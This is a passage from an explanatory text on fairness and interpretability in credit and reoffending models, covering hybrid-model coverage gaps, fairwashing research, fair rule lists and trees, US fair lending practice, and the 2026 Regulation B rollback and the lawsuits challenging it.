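A lender can also use a hybrid model, which decides some applications by readable rules and sends the rest to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) examines which people the rules cover. One hybrid for predicting reoffending has three rules, which cover people aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes, people aged 24 to 30 with more than five, and people aged 30 or over with one to three. A random forest decides all other cases, so no defendant under 24 can get a readable decision.

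The researchers measure this inequality as a coverage gap:

coverage gap = highest share of any group decided by rules − lowest share of any group decided by rules

They trained hybrids with four methods on COMPAS (7,214 people), Adult (48,842) and a US census survey used to predict employment (208,358), and compared groups by age, sex and race. For each method and data set, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled records and kept those with nearly the best accuracy for their level of coverage.

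Large gaps appeared in nearly all settings, and some came close to 1, meaning that the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On COMPAS, the rules from one method generally covered a smaller share of Black defendants than of other defendants. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of cases, partly because overall coverage limits how large a gap can be. With two groups of equal size, rules that cover 10% of people can produce a gap of at most 0.20, while rules that cover half can produce a gap of 1.

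Hybrids of nearly equal accuracy had very different gaps, so a developer can look for one that treats groups more equally. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested this by changing two of the training methods to reject any set of rules with a gap above 0.05. The gaps on new records fell substantially, while accuracy hardly changed and the models needed few or no extra rules. The predictions often became fairer too. With one method, tightening the limit on the gap between men and women from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average difference in true positive rates from about 0.25 to 0.18 among the COMPAS models with the highest coverage.

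The limit did not make individual treatment less arbitrary, since many people still got a readable decision from some of the near-equal models and a black-box decision from others. Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee equal benefit, since the researchers have not yet tested whether people understand their decisions better. Coverage matters to a lender because applicants sent to the black box must rely on post hoc explanations, which can be wrong.

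### Fairwashing

A dishonest lender could choose an explanation because it makes an unfair black box look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company facing a group of people who complain about its decisions and demand a general explanation. The company collects the black box's decisions about them and searches for short lists of rules that imitate these decisions. The search minimises

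(1 − β) × disagreement with the black box + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules

A higher β produces explanations that look fairer but match the black box less often. The company generates many lists and shows the complainants the most convenient one.

The researchers tried this on random forests trained on Adult and on ProPublica's reoffending data. For each forest, they generated 600 lists, kept those whose gap in positive predictions was at most half the forest's, and chose the one that agreed with the forest most often.

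| Data set | Black box's gap | Gap in the explanation | Agreement with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On Adult, an auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the black box but the least important in the explanation. Explanations that looked fair were even easier to find for single decisions. The researchers took 2,634 women for whom the black box had predicted a low income and for whom similar people in the data showed a clear gap between the sexes. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had no gap among similar people.

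An explanation can agree with the black box on most decisions and still make it look fairer than it is. If two groups are the same size, changing the decision for 7.2% of one group, or 3.6% of everyone, can reduce the gap between them from 0.13 to 0.058. The explanation would still agree with the black box for more than 96% of people. The reoffending explanation is less convincing, because it gives the wrong decision for a quarter of the people whose decisions it is supposed to explain.

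*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that misleading explanations can also work for people outside the original group and for other black boxes, so the researchers expect detection to be difficult. They propose measuring the risk by finding the range of fairness gaps among all explanations that closely match the black box. If the range is wide, a small gap in the company's chosen explanation is little evidence that the black box is fair.

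An auditor can measure the gap from the decisions, so fairwashing mainly endangers applicants, who see only what the company shows them, and regulators who accept a summary instead of the records. A lender that decides by a published scorecard cannot mislead applicants or regulators this way, because the scorecard is the rule it applies.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Even an honest lender's explanations can be worse for one group. Suppose explanations match a black-box model's decisions for 90% of applicants, and one group makes up a tenth of applicants. The rate could be 92% for everyone else and only 72% for that group. More than a quarter of the group would then get an explanation that doesn't match the decision, and nobody could tell this from the overall rate.

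Jabbar Zare and colleagues recount several studies that found such differences. Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found that the quality of post hoc explanations differed between subgroups. Dhaini and colleagues (2025) found differences by gender in methods that show which words influenced a language model. The disparities can appear in methods such as LIME and SHAP even when the model's predictions are fair, so a lender that checks only approval and error rates would miss them. Lenders should therefore test these methods separately for each group.

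Even with a readable model, groups can also differ in how much their members must change to reverse a refusal. If most members of one group fall 10 points short of a scorecard's cutoff and most members of another fall 2 points short, everyone gets an exact explanation, but it is much more useful to the second group.

### Finding an unfair rule by reading it

Supporters of readable models argue that they help people find and correct bias. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, give this as one reason for building such models, though they do not test it. Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, provide examples that make the argument easier to judge. Their program, FairCORELS, learns lists of rules that a reader checks from the top, stopping at the first that applies. These two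 lists predict who in the Adult data earns more than $50,000:

| Rule | No fairness limit | Limit on the gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain of $5,119 or more: high | Capital gain of $5,119 or more: high |
| 2 | Single: low | Not in a professional occupation: low |
| 3 | Private sector and bachelor's degree: high | Private sector and over 50 hours a week: low |
| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: high | Aged 36 to 61: high |
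| 5 | Capital loss of $1,882 to $1,978: high | Everyone else: low |
| 6 | Everyone else: low | |
| Accuracy | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.091 | 0.019 |

The fairness limit removed the rule about single people, which a lender reading the first list would probably question. But the second list has its own strange rule, which predicts a low income for people who work very long hours in the private sector. It probably closes the gap because more men than women work such hours, so fewer men receive a positive prediction. A lender using a similar rule would have to tell some applicants that it refused them for working too much. People can see this problem by reading the list, but a black box trained under the same limit could contain the same pattern without anyone noticing.

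The examples also show that a suspicious rule may not be unfair by every measure. The first list had a gap of only 0.013 in true positive rates. When the researchers limited that gap instead, the rule about single people stayed, the gap fell to 0.008 and accuracy was 0.823.

Meeting a fairness limit reduced accuracy much more on COMPAS. The researchers measured departures from equalized odds by adding the between-group differences in true and false positive rates. The fairness limit reduced this total from 0.217 to 0.048, but accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.591. For comparison, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right more than half the time, since somewhat under half of the defendants reoffended according to the records.

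FairCORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest total of error plus a small penalty for each rule, and accepts a new best list only if it meets the fairness limit. The tests used 30,300 people and 144 possible conditions from the Adult dataset, and 5,200 people and 166 possible conditions from the COMPAS dataset. If the search stored four million partial lists, it stopped without proving that its answer was the best.

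At low levels of unfairness, FairCORELS generally did better than a logistic regression trained for fairness. It was competitive with a neural network also trained for fairness, although the network did better on COMPAS when the fairness criterion was equal approval rates. The network had only eight units in each hidden layer, so a larger black box might have done better. In these tests, FairCORELS made its predictions without the trait that defined the groups, which was sex on Adult and race on COMPAS. A lender could therefore use it without knowing an applicant's group at the time of the decision.

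### Optimal trees with a fairness limit

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) search for the most accurate small tree that meets a fairness limit. They describe each tree with yes-or-no variables that record the question at each branching point and the prediction at each leaf. Further variables trace each person's path through the tree. A limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates becomes a pair of linear inequalities, and standard optimisation software can solve the problem. The lender can also limit differences in true or false positive rates, or compare only people with similar legitimate risk factors.

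One study tested decision trees with one to three levels of questions on German Credit (1,000 people), COMPAS (6,172) and Adult (30,162), allowing three hours for each. At the same level of disparity, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees on new records. The trees consistently reached almost equal treatment of groups by the chosen measure, which the other methods rarely did. The trees' small size probably helped.

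A loss of 4.2 points means 42 more wrong decisions per 1,000 people, far more than the loss from using additive models in the studies described earlier. Much of the 4.2-point loss probably comes from allowing only three questions on any path. A lender that can accept a longer model should therefore try an additive model with a fairness penalty before concluding that a readable model has to lose this much accuracy.

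Searching for fair trees is harder than searching for ordinary sparse trees, because the program can't choose the best version of each branch separately. Suppose a lender wants two groups of equal size to receive the same number of approvals, and each branch of its tree has two possible versions:

| Branch | Version | Errors | Extra approvals for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 10 | 30 |
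| Left | B | 14 | 0 |
| Right | C | 12 | 0 |
| Right | D | 13 | −30 |

Choosing the version with fewer errors in each branch gives A and C, with 22 errors but 30 extra approvals for group 1. B and C meet the fairness condition with 26 errors, but A and D meet it with only 23. The program therefore has to keep D as an option, even though C has fewer errors and no disparity of its own.

According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023), methods like the one Jo and colleagues use do not scale well beyond small data sets and shallow trees. A faster method from Van der Linden and colleagues (2022) still finds the best tree. It calculates the smallest and largest final disparity each version of a branch could produce, and discards versions that cannot lead to a better fair tree. A lender with several hundred thousand records could also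 train a small tree on a sample and use the rest to check its accuracy and disparity, because a tree with at most eight leaves needs far fewer records than a boosted model.

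## How US lenders search for less discriminatory models

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on public benchmarks. US lenders have had a legal reason to look for discrimination in their credit models for nearly 50 years. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, call this work probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. They interviewed people who do fair lending work and found that most lenders search much less thoroughly than the research would allow. In July 2026, a new federal rule removed much of the legal reason to search.

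### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other home loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit. It originally banned only discrimination based on sex or marital status, but in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds.

A lender commits disparate treatment if it treats applicants differently because of a protected trait. Deducting points from women's scores is an obvious case. Refusing everyone from certain postal codes to keep out Black applicants is also disparate treatment, even though the rule doesn't mention race. Lenders also worry about disparate treatment when they use race to help a disadvantaged group, for example by giving it a lower threshold.

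Disparate impact concerns neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended. The doctrine comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that made a high school diploma and test scores job requirements without showing that they predicted performance.

A disparate impact case has three steps. The applicant first shows that the lender's model produces a disparity. The lender can then defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

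Suppose a lender uses model A from the five-model table. An applicant objects to its approval-rate ratio of 0.71, and the lender replies that the model's predictions are correct for 86% of applicants. The applicant then presents model B, which has a ratio of 0.83 and an accuracy of 85.5%. The result depends on whether a model that makes five more mistakes per 1,000 applicants serves the lender's need equally well. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the test used to be whether less disparate means could reasonably achieve the need "as well", but regulators never set a numerical threshold for this.

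### Who took part in the interviews

Enforcement of employment law depends mostly on workers' complaints. Financial regulators can also examine lenders routinely, without suspecting a violation, and tell them to correct weaknesses before they lead to a formal case. Black and colleagues asked how this difference affects what lenders do.

The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. They did not reach small lenders or state regulators, and some participants may have described their employers too favourably. The study is therefore good evidence of which practices exist and why, but it cannot show exactly how common each one is.

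Everyone interviewed from an institution covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team. Lenders typically begin by rating each model's risk, and models that approve or price loans rank near the top. They then review the model's features. According to a former regulator, many lenders keep lists of green features, which have a clear link to creditworthiness, yellow features, which need more analysis, and red features, which modellers may not use. Even a feature that doesn't name a protected trait can be a problem if it correlates strongly with one.

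The riskiest models usually get a full test for disparate impact, often using the approval-rate ratio and race estimated from names and addresses. One institution instead compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. This comparison doesn't show whether another model would predict as well with a smaller disparity. One lawyer's firm often skips statistical testing if the inputs are ordinary credit data, partly because its staff aren't sure what they would change.

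### Dropping one feature at a time

Most participants said that if a model fails the test, their firms look for an alternative by "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one feature, retrains the model, and measures its performance and disparity again. It then restores that feature and removes the next. For a model with 30 features, this produces 30 alternatives.

Drop-one analysis takes little computation and is easy to explain to a regulator, but it can miss the combined effect of several features. Suppose postal code and local house prices carry much the same information about race. If the lender drops either one, the retrained model can rely more on the other, and the disparity barely changes. Dropping both might reduce it, but drop-one analysis removes only one feature at a time. Testing every pair would take 435 models, and testing every combination of the 30 features would take more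 than a billion. The method also leaves the type of model and its settings unchanged. Several participants said that drop-one analysis no longer works for complex models.

A few lenders search much more widely. They build thousands of candidates with different features and settings, and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the best. The choice depends on this tolerance. In the five-model table, a tolerance of 1% leaves A, B and C, and the lender chooses B. A tolerance of 2% adds D, which has the highest ratio in the table and is also readable. A lender that accepts no loss of performance keeps A.

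One engineer's firm used generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, and found them far more effective than drop-one. The search gets harder as the number of demographic groups grows, because a change that helps one group can hurt another. One engineer described testing a two-by-seven grid of demographic groups.

### Keeping race data from the modellers

Many lenders don't let the people who build models see applicants' race or sex. A separate team holds this information and runs the tests. Lenders do this to avoid disparate treatment, since a modeller who never sees applicants' race is unlikely to build it into a model.

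In some firms, modellers may not see the test results either. One engineer said that modellers were told to change a model that had failed but not what was wrong with it, so they had to guess at a change and send the model back. Participants thought this might have worked for small models that were easy to rebuild, but they found it a serious obstacle with larger ones, and some had left their jobs over it.

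One institution gives its modellers an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anybody's race. The institution limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who tried 150 variations might be able to infer demographic information. The limit also makes it less likely that a modeller picks a variation that looks fair only by chance.

The legal worry also determines which fairness methods lenders will consider. Separate thresholds use an applicant's group in the decision itself, while the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues uses it only in training. Many lenders consider both too risky. They are more comfortable measuring the disparity of finished models and choosing among them. One engineer's legal department approved a search that used these measurements to decide which settings to try next, as the constrained search by Perrone and colleagues does. Black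 and colleagues think lenders exaggerate the legal risk of using group data during development. But a lender's lawyers have little reason to test that view in court, so the weaker methods remain the safer choice.

### Who can reject the fairer model

A lender that finds a fairer model may not use it. Business executives make that decision, with advice from fair lending teams. An engineer explained that company policy lets an executive reject the alternative as not worth its cost, as long as the business accepts the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer at another firm did not think lenders had to make unprofitable decisions.

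The business side also usually decides how much performance an alternative may lose, and it often allows almost no loss. Some lenders measure performance by the KS statistic, which is the largest gap, at any single cut-off, between the share of defaulters refused and the share of other borrowers refused. A model that refuses 70% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers at its best cut-off has a KS of 0.50. One participant had met modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49. Another said modellers often argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC is meaningful. That change amounts to one more correctly ranked pair of borrowers in a million, which is far too small to detect with an ordinary validation set.

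The same lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. A participant asked why a loss that lenders tolerate in that case should matter when it would reduce a disparity. The comparison isn't exact, because the fairer model would start with lower performance and might also get worse over time. Still, a lender that tolerates a 5% decline will struggle to show that a loss of 0.1% is unacceptable.

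Staff responsible for model risk also take part in these arguments, and they tend to resist any loss of performance. Their work grew out of guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The agencies asked banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it may fail, and to have independent staff challenge it. They treated understanding a model as part of controlling risk but did not require the model itself to be readable, so a bank could use boosted trees if it could document and test them adequately.

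### Examinations and paperwork

Participants said regulators' examinations drove their work more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer whose firm was examined "all the time" said it searched for less discriminatory alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination, and wouldn't review its models at all without the legal risk. A participant who knew the insurance industry, where regulators had made no similar demand, had not seen regular testing there.

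Lenders tend to do only what examiners check. One engineer said that firms tested mostly for race and sex and had little interest in the other protected traits, because regulators seemed satisfied. If a lender wants to launch a model with a disparity, it often prepares a memo for the regulator, listing the model's features, performance and test results and explaining why it rejected any fairer alternative. A lender can use this memo to document a serious search or to defend a decision it had already made. One engineer saw a large difference between firms that want to show they are trying and firms that want to find a better model.

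Many participants blamed vague rules and wanted the regulator to specify an acceptable loss of performance. But the lack of detailed rules had also allowed a few firms to replace drop-one with better methods. A fixed number would settle many arguments within firms, but lenders might then treat it as the most performance they ever have to give up.

### Judging an alternative in court

Neither side in a lawsuit can establish whether one model is better than another just by testing both on existing records. Laufer and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd rule that approves exactly the people in the lender's old records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. If no two applicants have identical records, the rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data. No lender could use it, because it provides no sensible way to decide on the next applicant.

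They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court should reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original in future use and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If the two models are of the same type, measuring both on representative records may be enough. If the lender uses logistic regression and the applicant proposes a large neural network, the court also has to consider whether the network has just memorised the records.

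A lender may also learn only in hindsight that another model would have been less discriminatory. Suppose two models look equally accurate and fair during development, and the lender picks one arbitrarily. A year of new applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller disparity. The lender could not have known this, so it seems unfair to hold it liable for the past year. But a court that wants to prevent future discrimination has good reason to require the lender to switch models. Laufer and colleagues leave this conflict to the courts, but argue that only the data available during development can fairly show whether the lender did something wrong.

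A search often rejects a model that later proves fairer, as happened in the researchers' experiments, so they doubt that courts should punish lenders for this. If courts did, any of the 99 models rejected by a lender that tested 100 could become evidence against it, while a lender that tested none would face no such evidence.

Lenders may also claim that an accurate model cannot have a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues work out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as

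utility = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of creditworthy applicants it approves, FPR is the share of future defaulters it approves, and λ sets how much the second counts. If group 1 repays more often than group 2, some set of decisions has equal approval rates and at least the current model's utility whenever that utility is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' repayment rates.

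In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, 500 people in group 1 and 250 in group 2 would repay. With λ = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.80. The lender could reach it by approving all 750 creditworthy applicants and 250 future defaulters from group 2. The model in that example approved 80% of creditworthy applicants and 12% of future defaulters, so its utility was 0.68. Because this is below the limit, the lender could not argue that equal approval rates were mathematically impossible at that level of performance.

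This refutes the claim of impossibility but does not give the lender a usable model. The formula covers every possible way of choosing applicants, including random decisions and choices that nobody could predict from their records. An applicant who wants to win at the third step still has to produce a realistic alternative.

### Comparing types of model

A lender that lacks the resources to train thousands of candidate models might start by comparing a few types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* tests this approach on public US mortgage records from 2021. Most of its researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group that is suing over the 2026 rule. They call comparing types a "horizontal" search and tuning one type a "vertical" search.

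They trained five types of model, each with fixed settings, to predict whether a lender had denied an application. A true positive here is a correctly predicted denial. The table gives the differences between Black and white applicants in percentage points.

| Type of model | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
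| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

Nearest neighbours predicts the majority outcome among the five most similar past applications. Naive Bayes treats the features as unrelated once the outcome is known. The random forest was the most accurate, with a median accuracy just above 67%, but had by far the largest gaps in error rates. It also had the smallest gap in precision, so a lender that measured only precision would have considered it the fairest. Logistic regression and nearest neighbours were fairly accurate and had much smaller gaps in error rates.

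These differences are large enough to justify trying several types of model, but the study is weak evidence about which type is fairest. The public records contain neither credit scores nor repayments. The researchers had to assume that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted, so the models learned to imitate past lenders, including any discrimination. Different model settings might also have changed the ranking. One of the study's measures also seems to contain an error. The researchers define it as the average of the first two gaps, which would be 33.5 for the random forest, but they report 24.

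Models that included race as an input often had a lower denial rate for Black applicants than versions without it, and the naive Bayes model that used race had the lowest rate of all. A US lender could hardly adopt that model, because using race as an input is the clearest violation of the rule against disparate treatment.

### Should lenders have a duty to search?

The best argument for requiring lenders to search for less discriminatory models is that they can do it much more easily than applicants. The lender has the records and the software and is already comparing models. A refused applicant would have to suspect a disparity, sue, obtain the data and build a competing model. By then, the lender may have used its original model for years.

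Cost is a weak objection to a modest search. Training each model cost Hays and colleagues almost nothing, so staff time is probably the main expense. One engineer's firm sets a budget and tries as many models as it allows. Finding the fairest model may be impractical, but Laufer and colleagues point out that this hardly matters if the law counts only significant improvements. A lender that has come close to the best possible result then faces little legal risk from an applicant who presents a slightly fairer model.

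The legal risk is harder to dismiss, because a search requires information about race and creates records that an opponent could use. One lawyer interviewed said that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's risk. A legal duty to search would remove part of this problem, particularly if the law also protected lenders that search in good faith and clarified how they may use group data.

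The duty to search needs careful wording because there is no threshold, but that is a poor reason not to search. Before seeing the candidate models, a lender could set the loss in performance it will tolerate, perhaps based on the decline it accepts in models already in use. A stricter duty to adopt the fairer model is harder to defend if that model causes a real loss, because somebody then has to decide how much loss the lender should accept for a smaller disparity. Disparate impact law has never required lenders to eliminate every disparity or to accept a loss of any size to reduce one.

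### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. It took effect on 21 July. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", since 1977, but it now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for this test. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

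The bureau reasons mainly from the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under several other laws, but it examined each one separately for language about the effects of an action. The employment statute, for example, forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this wording covers disparate impact. The bureau also cites an April 2025 presidential order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible.

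The bureau acknowledges that committee reports from both houses of Congress supported the effects test before Congress amended the Act in 1976. The Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide for applying the Act. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the reports can supply what the text leaves out. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that they only confirm what the text already means. NCLC adds that Congress amended ECOA several times without rejecting the regulators' interpretation.

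The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposed rule. Most opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but the bureau adopted the rule as proposed.

The new rule still forbids disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of a neutral feature as a proxy for race. A lender that chose model A because it approved fewer Black applicants would break the law, but a lender that chose A because its accuracy was 0.005 higher, knowing that B was fairer, probably would not break the regulation as it now stands. Lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons.

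### The lawsuits

Opponents have filed at least two suits against the revised ECOA rule. On 27 May 2026, two advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued in Washington together with BLDS and SolasAI, companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA and that the bureau adopted it improperly. Among other things, they object to the bureau's cost-benefit analysis and to a comment period of only 32 days.

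The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it applies while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) later reported that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It predicted that the losing side will appeal and said the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, challenging the same three changes. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

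### What housing law and the states still require

Mortgage lenders still have a federal reason to look for less discriminatory models. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans to buy, repair or improve a home, and loans secured on one. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but this would not undo the court's ruling. But the Act does not prohibit discrimination by age or marital status, so a model that disadvantages older mortgage applicants raises fewer problems under federal law than it did before July.

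For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, much depends on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. State courts can interpret their own laws without following the bureau's reading of ECOA. A lender that uses one model nationwide may therefore find it simpler to keep testing for disparate impact everywhere than to maintain a separate process for these states.

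Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under ECOA itself, but they would have to persuade a court that the bureau has misread the statute.

### Whether lenders still search

The 35 interviews took place before the rule changed, so they cannot show how lenders have responded. They give reason to expect lenders to search less, especially for loans that housing law does not cover. Participants said they worried more about examinations than lawsuits, and federal examinations have changed the most. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the bureau told Congress it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The remaining pressure to search comes mostly from private lawsuits and the states.

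Some lenders will probably keep searching for less discriminatory models because they make mortgages, operate in states with strict laws, or expect a court or a later government to restore the old rule. Testing the next model costs them little because they already have the staff and software. But a fair lending team that finds a less discriminatory model now has a weaker argument to give executives for sacrificing any accuracy to use it.
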